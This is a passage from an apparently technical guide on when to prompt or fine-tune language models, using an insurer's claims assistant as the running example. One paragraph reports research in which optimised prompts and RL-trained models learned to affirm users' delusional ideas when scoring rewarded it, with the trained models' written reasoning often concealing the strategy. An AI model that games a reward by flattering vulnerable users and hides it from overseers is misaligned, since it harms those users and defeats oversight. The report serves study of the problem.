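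Behaviour that is needed only occasionally is easier to prompt for than to train. If the insurer wants a formal tone only in replies to complaints, its software can add that instruction to the prompt when a message is a complaint. Training the model to make this distinction would require examples of both formal and ordinary replies, because a model trained only on formal ones would probably become formal everywhere. A detachable adapter is a possible compromise if the software can detect when to attach it.

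### Does it change faster than the organisation can retrain?

Suppose a round of retraining takes three weeks, including new examples and tests. A tone that changes every few years can go into the weights, but a list of approved repair firms that changes monthly would be out of date most of the time. An instruction to use the new list would also have to overcome what the model learned from the old one.

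An organisation can edit a prompt in minutes, so it can also introduce mistakes quickly. Dingler recounts that in May 2025 a single unreviewed change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, put politically charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing its prompts and requiring a review of every change. Prompts need the same tests and version records as other software, even though this makes editing them somewhat slower.

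The underlying model also changes, and a prompt may not transfer to its replacement. Prompts transferred well in tests by Agrawal and colleagues, where those optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 mini itself. But in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a grammar-correction prompt optimised for Gemini cut Qwen3 8B's score from 50.7 to 23.6. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that handwritten prompts worked better with Claude Sonnet 4.6 than one optimised for a DeepSeek model. An organisation that relies on prompts should therefore budget for testing and rewording them whenever the model changes, though this will usually cost less than repeating the training.

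### Does it differ by user or permission?

A trained model uses the same weights for every user, so if the insurer trained its assistant on claim files, one customer's details could appear in another customer's conversation. An instruction to keep the details secret would make a leak less likely but not impossible. Software outside the model can check who is asking before it fetches a file, and the model cannot reveal a file that is in neither its weights nor its prompt.

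Separate adapters can handle some differences between groups. The insurer could train one voice for customers and another for brokers, and load the right adapter after login. Adapters work badly for confidential text, because every combination of permissions would need its own adapter, and removing a document would mean retraining.

### Must it hold without exception, or be open to inspection?

Fine-tuning makes a behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A model that follows a rule 99.9 per cent of the time breaks it about 1,000 times in a million calls. These breaches can have legal as well as technical consequences. Dingler cites a 2024 ruling in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a refund policy that its support chatbot had invented.

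If software can check a rule mechanically, software should enforce it. Constrained decoding can restrict a field to its allowed values, and ordinary code can reject a payment above a limit whatever the model writes. A rule against giving legal advice requires judgement, and a guard classifier will sometimes get it wrong. Training and a guard can each catch some of the other's failures here, but neither is fully reliable. If a single failure would be unacceptable, the organisation should have a person approve the action or not let the assistant perform it.

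Prompts are also easier to inspect than weights. An auditor can read a rule in a system prompt and see who changed it and when, but can't find the same rule by reading the model's weights. Biddulph and Carroll found that being able to read the prompt was useful even when software, in this case GEPA, had written it. In one of their settings, the scoring rewarded the model for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user trusted AI. GEPA's prompts usually described this strategy explicitly, while the written reasoning of the RL-trained models often did not. Deleting those instructions from the prompts reduced the behaviour and kept much of the legitimate improvement.

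An organisation can read a prompt to see what it told the model to do, but it still has to test whether the model complies. Biddulph and Carroll saw rare cases in which a prompt produced the unwanted behaviour indirectly, and their method may miss faults the model already had.

### Does the volume pay?

Training can save money by removing instructions from the prompt. At an illustrative price of $5 per million input tokens, a 2,000-token style guide costs $0.01 per call. Many providers discount caching, which reuses earlier computation when prompts begin with the same text. If the cached price is a tenth of the normal price, the guide costs $0.001 per call. A $5,000 tuning project that removes the guide therefore pays for itself after 500,000 calls at full price, or 5 million with caching.

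That assumes the tuned model costs no more to run and needs none of the guide. If the tuned model costs $7.50 per million input tokens and each call contains another 1,000 tokens of messages and documents, those tokens cost an extra $0.0025 per call. The savings from leaving out the guide have to cover that before they start to repay the cost of training. The table leaves out the cost of output.

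| Price of guide | Price of tuned model | Saving per call | Calls to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Same | $0.01 | 500,000 |
| Cached | Same | $0.001 | 5 million |
| Full | 50 per cent higher | $0.0075 | about 667,000 |
| Cached | 50 per cent higher | −$0.0015 | never |

A company that hosts its own model also pays for hardware even when no customers are using it. If the base model lasts only a year before the company has to retrain, the project must break even within that year. At full price and with no surcharge, breaking even takes about 1,370 calls a day.

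Computation is often a small part of the cost of a fine-tuning project. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) priced training at $25 per million tokens. At that rate, three passes over 500 examples of 1,000 tokens each would cost $37.50. Most of a $5,000 budget would pay people to write and check the examples and test the result.

The saving is larger if training lets a small model replace a large one, which Ng lists among the good reasons to fine-tune. With the guide cached, input to the large model costs $0.006 per call. Input to a small tuned model that doesn't need the guide would cost $0.0005 per call, at $0.50 per million tokens. The project would then break even after about 910,000 calls instead of 5 million, provided the small model passed the same tests.

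### OpenAI's withdrawal, and who still trains

OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to newcomers on 7 May 2026. On 2 July 2026 it stopped new training by organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The end date for everyone else is 6 January 2027.

A fine-tuned model shuts down with its base model, so a customer who tuned GPT-4.1 just before the January deadline could use the result for little more than a week, until 14 January. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, but does not promise to. In the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer asked whether the money spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted.

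OpenAI emailed developers its reasons for ending self-serve fine-tuning, which Sawers (2026) quotes in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that fewer uses require fine-tuning. Arize's word tests support the claim of improvement. But GPT-5.5 fell below half in Vasileva's tests with seven rules, so some reasons to train remain.

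Some companies are training more than before. Laurie Voss of Arize, whom Sawers also quotes, says a few specialists, such as the coding-tool companies Cursor and Cognition, run continuous RL on their own production systems, while most others improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model they leave unchanged. Arize and Tessl, which published Sawers's article, both sell software for that second group, so they have an interest in this account. Google still offers managed fine-tuning of Gemini, and Amazon offers it for Claude. A customer who tunes a model with downloadable weights doesn't depend on a provider's retirement schedule.

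Ng estimates that about 75 per cent of the teams that fine-tune could get good results by simpler means, and knows of no better method than fine-tuning for the other 25 per cent. The figure comes from Ng's impressions of several companies, not a survey. It also covers only teams that already fine-tune, so the share of all teams that need fine-tuning is presumably much smaller. Ng reports that the vast majority of applications built by Ng's teams use no fine-tuning.

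### The insurer's assistant

The insurer wants four behaviours from its assistant, which also needs policy terms and customer records. The answers to the questions suggest a different starting point for most of these.

| Need | Answers that matter most | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Claim record | The claims software must always be able to read it | A schema, with the fields described in the prompt |
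| House style | Nearly every reply needs it, it changes slowly, and parts are hard to put into words | A prompt with sample replies, then training if the tests still fail |
| Declining legal questions | Failures are costly, and the boundary needs judgement and review | A written rule, with a guard classifier as a second check |
| Domain fluency | The vocabulary is stable and useful in most calls | A current model with a short glossary |
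| Policy terms | They are facts that change and vary between customers | Retrieval of the customer's own policy |
| Customer records | They are private and can change daily | A database lookup after login |

The schema cannot prevent the assistant from recording a burst pipe as storm damage. If this keeps happening, the insurer should first add a definition and an example to the prompt. Training becomes reasonable if those fail and the insurer has enough correctly labelled claims.

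House style is the strongest candidate for training, though not on cost alone. Suppose the insurer's assistant handles 2,000 messages a day, with one call for each. By the simplest calculation, the $5,000 project would pay for itself in 250 days at the full token price, but would take nearly seven years with caching. The insurer would have to justify training by better replies, and test for them by comparing the tuned model with the untuned model, using the insurer's best prompt, on the same customer messages.

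## Output formats and tool calls

The claim record is the easiest of the insurer's requirements to test, because software can check most of it. It has to meet three separate demands. It must be well-formed JSON, with every bracket, comma and quotation mark in place, or the claims software cannot read it. It must fit the schema, which sets the required fields and the type or permitted values of each one. Its values must also be correct. Suppose the customer with the burst pipe writes on Thursday 3 December 2026, and the assistant produces this record:

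```
{"policy_number": "4471902836",
 "date_of_loss": "2026-12-01",
 "cause": "storm",
 "third_party_affected": false}
```

This record is well-formed JSON and fits the schema. All four fields are present, the policy number has ten digits, "storm" is a permitted cause and the last field holds true or false. The date is also correct. But the cause should be escape of water, and the wet ceiling in the flat below means a third party is affected. The claims software would accept the record and might send the claim to the wrong team.

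Software can prevent errors such as a missing bracket or a "yes" where the schema requires "true", or catch them as soon as they appear. But if the record gives the wrong cause, someone has to compare it with the customer's message to find the mistake.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding can guarantee that output has valid syntax and follows the right schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how the API converts a new schema, during the first request that uses it, into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can describe structures nested to any depth. The conversion usually takes less than ten seconds, and the API stores the result for later requests.

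During writing, the software keeps track of the grammar's state, meaning which brackets and fields are open and what may come next. At the start of the claim record, an opening brace is legal and a letter is not. Once the text reaches the value of "cause", only tokens that begin a permitted cause are legal. The software applies these limits as a mask before it rescales the remaining probabilities. If v(x) is 1 for a legal token and 0 for an illegal one, the new probability is

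p′(x) = p(x)·v(x) / Σ p(y)·v(y)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks a token, updates the grammar's state and repeats the calculation.

Rescaling one token at a time can produce an answer to which the model originally gave a very low probability. Suppose the permitted causes are "escape of water", "water pollution" and "storm", and the model gives "burst" a probability of 0.5, "water" 0.3, "escape" 0.15 and "storm" 0.05. The mask removes "burst" because no permitted cause begins with it, and rescaling doubles the others to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. "Water" had a high probability because the likely next word was "leak", but the grammar allows only "pollution" after "water". If the model gave "pollution" a probability of 0.01 at that point, the mask raises it to 1. Software that samples at random will then choose "water pollution" for six such records in ten. But if "escape"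 always leads to "of water", the model's original probability for "escape of water" was 0.15, 50 times the 0.003 for "water pollution".

Rescaling the probabilities of complete legal answers instead would give "escape of water" a probability of 74 per cent. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) explains that sampling exactly in this way is intractable, so practical methods only approximate it.

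### What training adds to the mask

Training can solve the same problem by changing the probabilities before the mask applies. After fine-tuning on correct claim records, the model might give "escape" a probability of 0.95 and "burst" 0.01, so the mask would remove 1 per cent of the probability instead of half. Listing the permitted causes in the prompt can have much the same effect, which is why a schema works best when the prompt also describes it.

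In August 2024 OpenAI reported that a new version of GPT-4o, trained to follow complicated schemas, did so 93 per cent of the time on the company's own benchmark without constrained decoding, and 100 per cent of the time with it. A GPT-4 model from June 2023 had scored below 40 per cent. The guarantee that output would match the schema did not cover refusals or answers cut off by the length limit, and OpenAI warned that the values could still be wrong.

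Models have since come close to perfect schema compliance, but the values they fill in are much less accurate. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema to fill in. GPT-5.4's answers fitted the schema 99.3 per cent of the time, but only 79.8 per cent of its values matched the reference exactly, and 46.9 per cent of its records were right in every field. The best score for values was 83.0 per cent on ordinary text and 23.7 per cent on long meeting transcripts.

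Singh and colleagues scored strictly, counting "United States" as wrong where the reference had "American" and the right items as wrong if they were in the wrong order. They also turned off the models' reasoning where they could. The true rate of harmful errors is therefore probably lower than the measured error rate, but only a very large correction would close the gap between how often outputs fit the schema and how often they were correct.

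Small rates of invalid output matter when one task requires many calls. If each call produces a valid result 99 per cent of the time and failures are independent, ten calls all succeed 90 per cent of the time. At 93 per cent, the figure for training alone in 2024, they all succeed only 48 per cent of the time. One retry after each failure would raise the success rate per call from 99 to 99.99 per cent, but a model that fails on a difficult schema may fail again. Constrained decoding, where a provider offers it, is a simpler remedy for these failures than fine-tuning.

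### Whether strict formats harm reasoning

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that a strict format can make a model reason worse. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 76.0 per cent in ordinary text, 74.7 per cent when they asked for JSON and 49.3 per cent when they also prescribed a schema. Almost all of its JSON was readable, so broken syntax does not explain the loss. But JSON sometimes helped on classification tasks. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, became better at choosing among 49 diagnoses.

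One cause was the order of the fields. When asked to join the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every response in OpenAI's JSON mode. A model writes from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the answer cannot improve it.

Kurt wrote the rebuttal *Say What You Mean* for .txt, a company that sells structured-output software. Kurt objected that the text and JSON prompts were not equivalent. One JSON prompt told the model to use "the tool" but did not describe any tool, list the fields or mention JSON. Kurt rewrote the prompts and reran Llama 3 8B with and without constrained decoding. With constrained decoding, the model scored 78 per cent on the maths problems, against 77 without it. The scores were 77 against 73 on the last-letter task and 44 against 41 on tracking shuffled objects.

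The rebuttal did not hold for every model. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reproduced Kurt's findings on Llama 3 8B and then tested GPT-4o-mini. That model scored about the same in text and JSON on the maths and last-letter tasks, but on the shuffled-object task it scored 95.1 per cent in text and 89.8 per cent with a schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, those scores were 92.7 and 65.9 per cent.

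Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it with constrained decoding. Across six open-weight models, accuracy averaged 61.5 per cent in free text, 57.3 per cent when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7 per cent when constrained decoding also enforced it. Most of the loss came from the request. Constrained decoding reduced accuracy only slightly further, and it raised the share of valid answers from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent. Formatted answers were usually shorter than free ones, and the models changed right answers to wrong ones most often where the length had changed most, so the format seems often to have cut the working short.

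Three newer closed models in the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format. But Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7 to 52.5 per cent on hard competition maths when it had to answer in JSON. The larger Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89 per cent. Fan's schema required several fields of analysis besides the answer, and many of Haiku's responses were cut off at the length limit. Lee and colleagues used simple schemas and easier maths problems, which may well explain why they saw little or no loss.

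GPT-4o-mini scored 28 points lower in JSON even when Fan allowed it four times as many tokens, so length was not the whole explanation. In a separate test, Fan forced the model to submit each answer as a tool call. It then wrote almost no working, and its accuracy fell from 60 to 10 per cent. Fan also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Overall, the evidence suggests that a strict format does little harm on tasks that are easy for the model but can do serious harm on tasks near the limit of its ability.

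A good remedy is to let the model reason first and format afterwards. In one version, the model answers in ordinary text, and a second call converts the answer to JSON. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved results for 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened them for only two. Fan recovered about 80 per cent of Haiku's loss and 87 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's by having the model finish its reasoning before writing the JSON. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) proposes a version that needs only one call. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, which switches on the grammar.

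Models that reason before they answer already work roughly this way. With reasoning turned on, the open-weight models in Lee and colleagues' study lost almost nothing on maths, but their prose was still worse when they had to write in LaTeX, a typesetting notation.

Most of the insurer's record consists of facts copied from a message, so a current model should have little trouble with the format. Deciding whether a third party is affected may require more reasoning. If the insurer turns reasoning off to save money, it could add a short explanation field before the true-or-false field.

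### Tool calls and models fitted to one harness

A tool call is also structured output. The model receives a list of tools with a schema for each. To use one, it writes a marked block of text that names the tool and gives its arguments. The software around the model, called a harness, reads the block, runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. The insurer's assistant might call a tool to look up the customer's policy.

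Developers train models to write tool calls, and the training can favour one harness over another. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) describes a failure in Pi, an open-source coding harness. Pi's editing tool accepts a list of edits, each with the old text and the new. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes wrote both texts correctly but then added an invented field such as "requireUnique", so Pi rejected the call. Older Claude models didn't do this.

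Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code, its own harness, or something very similar. Claude Code's editing tool has a flatter layout with one optional extra field, and its software silently discards unknown fields. A model trained there would still complete the task after inventing a field, so RL would do little to discourage the habit. Anthropic has not published its training environments, so this explanation is a guess.

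The fault was also hard to reproduce. It appeared in about 20 per cent of attempts to continue one user's long session, but never when Ronacher just asked the model to edit a file. An organisation should therefore test its tools in long, realistic sessions as well as in single requests. Anthropic's strict mode, which appears to use constrained decoding, removed the fault in Ronacher's tests.

Breunig's *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) argues that large developers are making their models less adaptable to other software by training their own harness designs into them. Customers could once have used fine-tuning to undo some of this, but OpenAI is withdrawing that option. Breunig expects such models to resemble "appliances" more than general platforms. Some businesses may welcome the greater reliability, but they would be tied more closely to one supplier.

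Models behave differently in different harnesses. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) found that a Claude Code setup made 92.4 per cent of its edits with the harness's own tools. In a generic harness built around shell commands, Opus 4.7 used the editing tool for 37.0 per cent of edits and GPT-5.5 for 0.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote small Python scripts instead. These figures show only habits, since a script can edit a file as correctly as a dedicated tool.

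Test scores give mixed support to Breunig's argument. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) took two models trained for the SWE-agent harness and tested them on filling in missing code. The 7-billion-weight model scored 24.5 inside the harness and 5.9 outside it. The 32-billion-weight model scored 66.6 outside the harness and 39.6 inside it, where it was limited to ten steps. When allowed 75 steps inside the harness, it scored 63.5.

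Developers can also train a model on a variety of tool formats. DeepSeek included many tool schemas and interaction formats in the training data for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), then tested the model in eight harness configurations. Its scores on DeepSWE, a coding test, ranged from 65.5 to 74.2 per cent. The best result came from another organisation's harness, so the model was evidently not fitted to DeepSeek's own software. Still, the 8.7-point range across harnesses was larger than the 6.7-point gap between its best score and that of its rival Kimi K3. *DCAS* (2026) found that skills learned in one harness can carry over to another. After fine-tuning on sessions recorded in Claude Code, a Qwen coding model improved from 35.4 to 39.2 per cent in a harness absent from its training.

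An organisation that trains a model on its own tools runs the same risk on a smaller scale. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to use a set of simple tools and then changed the tools. The model handled the change when they renamed the part of the call that holds the arguments. It did badly when a familiar tool kept its name but its new description forbade using it. Accuracy in that test was 29.8 points below normal before training and 50.4 points below after SFT. The model trained with RL held up better, though it also failed when the tools had to run in a new order.

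Lv and colleagues then replaced 30 per cent of the SFT data with altered examples, including renamed tools, unexpected error messages and tasks that the model could not complete. This cut the loss from 50.4 points to 4.1. When an essential tool failed and had no substitute, the model reported in 99.6 per cent of cases that it could not finish, up from 0.2 per cent. If the insurer trains its assistant to look up policies, some of the training examples should therefore include a failed lookup.

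### When to train a format

Fine-tuning a current model to produce ordinary JSON is rarely justified. The case is stronger for an unusual notation, such as an in-house query language or a compact code that an old claims system requires. A grammar can keep the output valid, but a model that has hardly seen the notation may give low probabilities to the right continuations. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem with XML, even though it is a common format. When constrained decoding forced GPT-5.4 nano to answer maths problems in XML, its accuracy fell by 59 points, and it filled the answer field with phrases about how to proceed. It had no such trouble with JSON, and they suspect that OpenAI had trained it for structured output in JSON alone. If the insurer does train a model on its own notation, it should keep using the grammar afterwards.

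Small models are also good candidates for fine-tuning. In the same study, six open-weight models with between 3 and 32 billion weights produced valid JSON only 65 per cent of the time without a mask. A mask can correct most of that, and a second formatting call can recover much of the lost accuracy. However, the extra call takes time and roughly doubles the number of tokens, so training may be worthwhile if the insurer wants a small model to fill in thousands of records a day in a single call. The training examples should include the other kinds of reply the model must still write, so that it does not use the record format for those too.

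Training can also correct wrong values in valid fields, such as "storm" for a burst pipe, and may not need many labelled examples. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025) fine-tuned models on expert labels for app updates and product reviews. Fine-tuning gave the best performance, even with few examples, and largely removed the differences between the models.

A practical grammar can't express some layouts. It can require a summary field, but it can't require the summary to put the most urgent damage first or to leave out details the handler already has. If ordinary code can test the rule, such as whether the repair costs add up to the stated total, the insurer should run the test and ask for a correction when it fails. If only a person can judge the layout, the insurer can collect summaries its handlers have approved, try a few of them in the prompt, and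 train on the rest if that isn't enough.

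## House style and tone

A company can turn part of its house style into rules. The insurer's guide might limit replies to 120 words, ban "at your earliest convenience" and forbid bullet points. Software can enforce these rules without any training, but a reply that follows them all can still sound wrong.

Suppose the guide also requires warmth, and the assistant drafts two replies to the customer with the burst pipe. One reads: "We have received your claim. A handler will contact you within one working day. Please retain damaged items for inspection." The other reads: "Thanks for telling us about the pipe. A handler will ring you tomorrow. Please keep anything that got wet so we can take a look." Both would pass the software's checks. The insurer wants the second because it mentions the pipe, names a day and uses conversational language. Adding "be warm" to the prompt might produce a reply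 like that, but it might also produce a whole paragraph of sympathy.

The word "warm" fits thousands of possible replies, and a model given only that word tends towards the kind of warmth that was already most probable. An example reply narrows the choice much further because it shows how long the sentences should be, what comes first, how much sympathy to offer and where to stop, including choices that nobody at the company has put into words. Training on such a reply corrects the model at every token. But examples also teach accidental features. If every sample reply is about a burst pipe, the samples do not show which features belong to the house tone and which belong to the topic.

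### Imitating authors with prompts and with training

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) is an unusually thorough comparison of examples in a prompt with examples in training, using literary writing. In the study, 28 writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing, imitated 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Haruki Murakami. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 excerpts of 200 to 450 words. For each excerpt, the writer received 20 passages by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of the content required. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt, and each wrote one excerpt per author.

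Five doctoral students in English helped write the style descriptions, which still left writers many choices. The one for Ottessa Moshfegh calls the characters amoral, frank and bleakly funny. Readers of her novels would recognise this, but a writer could achieve it in many ways. Chakrabarty and Dhillon argue that Marilynne Robinson's prose depends on choices such as when to pile up dependent clauses and when to move from an image to a reflection. They think nobody can specify these choices in a prompt, because the author makes them sentence by sentence.

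The researchers then bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described the content of each passage. Each training example used that description as the request and the original passage as the answer. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author, leaving out the passage that the model would have to imitate in the test.

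The 28 writers and 131 general readers judged pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They chose which was better written and, with the author's original passage beside them, which was closer to the author's style. The table shows how often the majority preferred the AI excerpt.

| AI excerpt from | Experts, quality | Experts, style | General readers, quality | General readers, style |
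|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 17.3% | 28.0% | 56.0% | 47.3% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 62.2% | 81.1% | 68.9% | 80.0% |

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation. Its current version has 516 general readers and analyses individual choices instead of majority votes. By that analysis, experts chose the fine-tuned excerpt 74 per cent of the time for style and 58 per cent for quality, and general readers chose it 80 and 70 per cent of the time. The paper gives the experts' result for style as an odds ratio of 8.16, which is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt (0.74/0.26, or about 2.85) divided by the odds of choosing the human one (about 0.35). This corresponds to roughly three choices in four, though it is easy to misread as a preference of eight to one.

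Training seems to have removed habits that the experts disliked. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts and 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Experts were much less likely to choose prompted excerpts that Pangram scored as more likely to be AI-written. Cliché density accounted for about 16 per cent of that effect in the prompted excerpts and close to zero in the fine-tuned ones.

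Training required on average 583 times as many tokens as prompting. The median cost per author was $81, including $3 to generate 100,000 words. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no sign that authors with more training text were imitated better. But the lowest cost for any author was $25, which, after subtracting the $3 for generation, implies close to 900,000 training tokens at their price of $25 per million, so the result does not show that a few hundred short replies would be enough.

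The two rows of the table also differ in ways other than training. The prompted excerpts came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from GPT-4o alone and covered 30. The 90 fine-tuned pairs contain only 30 AI excerpts, each matched with three human ones. All the models date from 2024. An insurer's voice is also much easier to imitate than a novelist's.

The general readers are probably a better guide to the insurer's customers than the experts. They leaned towards the prompted excerpts for quality even without fine-tuning, and often praised writing for being clear and easy to follow. Fine-tuning raised the AI's share of their votes by 13 points for quality and 33 for closeness to the author's style. If the insurer only wants its customers to find the replies well written, a prompt may be enough. The case for fine-tuning is stronger if it wants the replies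 to have a distinct house style.

### Conversational tone from 100 examples

Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, studied a task closer to the insurer's. They wanted short answers that sound natural when a voice assistant reads them aloud. Both work for Restack, which sponsored the research and sells software for deploying custom models, so the company benefits if readers decide to train one.

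They measured tone with the Flesch reading-ease score:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher Flesch Reading Ease scores mean easier text, and any answer that scored 60 or more counted as conversational. A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 65. At the same sentence length, a text with 1.7 syllables per word scores about 48, which is below the threshold.

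For each training example, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a question and answer from a section of a Wikipedia article, then rephrased the answer in a conversational tone, with up to three attempts to reach a score of 75. Marquardt and Brule fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and the small open model Llama 3.2 1B on 100 to 9,000 of these pairs. For comparison, they prompted the original models to answer in a spoken style, in one to four sentences, with a Flesch score above 60.

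| Model | Prompt only | Tuned on 100 pairs | Tuned on 9,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29.4% | 90.8% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.6% | 90.1% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.1% | 23.2–95.1%, depending on settings | 97.4% |

Training on 100 examples clearly worked for the two OpenAI models. Marquardt and Brule tried 18 combinations of learning rate, adapter size and numerical precision on Llama, and only three, all with the highest learning rate, passed 90 per cent with 100 examples. A team that trains its own small model on so little data should expect to search for settings that work. The answers kept their meaning, at least by a rough measure. Their similarity to the reference answers, scored with a separate model, stayed the same or rose slightly.

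The comparison with prompting is weaker, because the prompts described the tone without giving sample answers. Software can also measure the target. A prompted model wrote the training answers, and a program checked each one and requested another attempt if it failed. An organisation with the same target could run that check on live replies instead of training a model, though the extra attempts would add delay, which matters in speech. The experiment therefore shows that training can shift a measurable feature of tone with little data. It provides less evidence about warmth or choice of detail, which the Flesch score doesn't measure.

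### Newer models with samples in the prompt

The results for GPT-4o would matter less if newer models could pick up a voice from a few samples. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested whether six models available in January 2026 could imitate 100 people who had written Amazon reviews in a consistent style. Each prompt contained three reviews by one person and asked for a new one about a different kind of product. A model trained to recognise authors then measured the distance between the texts. On average, two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. An imitation counted as successful if it was less than 0.26 from the samples.

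GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded in 1.5 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro reached 32.5 per cent, but largely by copying. Under each of the two prompts tested, its reviews contained about 700 sentences identical to ones in the samples, whereas people's own reviews shared only 58 sentences with each other. Adding explicit style guidance to the prompt made little difference to most models and made Grok worse. GPT 5.2's reviews were on average 0.45 away from their targets, which is further than a stranger's review typically was.

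In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) tested how well the open model Qwen 3 32B could imitate 50 bloggers. On a similarity scale where higher means closer, two posts by the same blogger scored 0.76 and two by different bloggers scored 0.63. Compared with the blogger's own posts, the model's imitations scored 0.48 when it had no information about the blogger and 0.51 when it had five sample posts. A written profile of the blogger's style did no better than the samples. The model's imitations of different bloggers were easy to tell apart, so the samples did change its writing, but the results were still recognisably the model's own.

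The type of writing also matters. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave somewhat older models five writing samples from each of more than 400 people. The models came reasonably close to the writers' styles in news articles and emails but did poorly on blogs and forum posts, and more samples helped little. A claims reply is more like an email than a blog post, which is a reason to try prompting first.

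These three experiments tested whether a text could pass as the work of a particular person, which is a stricter standard than a house style usually has to meet. They show a persistent weakness of prompting, but none included a fine-tuned model, so they don't show how much training would now help.

### Between the prompt and the weights

Maintaining a separate set of weights for each person becomes expensive when a service has thousands of users. One alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and adjust the model's output probabilities for each user. In *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) try to calculate the adjustment that supervised fine-tuning would produce.

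The method runs the model over something the user has already written. At each position s, it records the residual rₛ, which is the difference between the correct prediction and the model's own. If the model gave the user's actual next word a probability of 0.2, the residual for that word is 0.8, and the residuals for all other words are negative. The scores z for the next token in the new text then become

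z′ = z + η Σ Mₛrₛ

where η sets the strength of the correction and Mₛ estimates how far a correction at position s would carry over to the new text if training had made it through the shared weights. To estimate Mₛ, the software runs the model repeatedly on both texts with random parts of the network switched off and measures how the scores in the two places rise and fall together.

With the open model Qwen3 8B, the method scored 0.44 for word overlap with researchers' own titles for their papers, compared with 0.46 for fine-tuning and 0.37 for examples in the prompt. In a test with limited budgets, it came close to fine-tuning with less than 7 per cent of the computation. Zhang and colleagues' other tasks were headlines and paraphrased tweets, so their results are little evidence about text as long as a customer reply. Word overlap is also only a loose measure of whether the output sounds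 like the original author.

Simpler adjustments have done worse. *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) raised the probability of word sequences that were common in the target text. This improved a measure of stylistic fit by 25 per cent on *Don Quixote*, while a prompt improved it by 77 per cent. It brought no improvement on news headlines or scientific abstracts, though a LoRA adapter fitted the news style very closely.

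Software can adjust an adapter's strength after training by multiplying its contribution by a number α, so that the weights become W + αBA. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) used this to reduce a figure of speech in which a writer corrects a word just used, as in "not a leak but a flood". The pilot fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 797 pairs with plainly worded answers. The density of the figure fell smoothly from 61.4 with the adapter off to 4.7 at full strength. An earlier attempt with preference optimisation alone had failed, although OpenAI's guide recommends that method for tone. One small pilot is not enough to show which method is better, but supervised fine-tuning is simpler to try first when a company already has good replies.

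### Making a style set for the insurer

The insurer should start with replies approved for their style, which will be far fewer than the replies its handlers have sent. It would help if one or two editors chose them all. Gupta and Ishihara found that five of their six models came closer to a person's style when that person's reviews were more alike. Their models were given the reviews in a prompt, but a training set that mixes the habits of 40 handlers would probably also teach a less distinct style.

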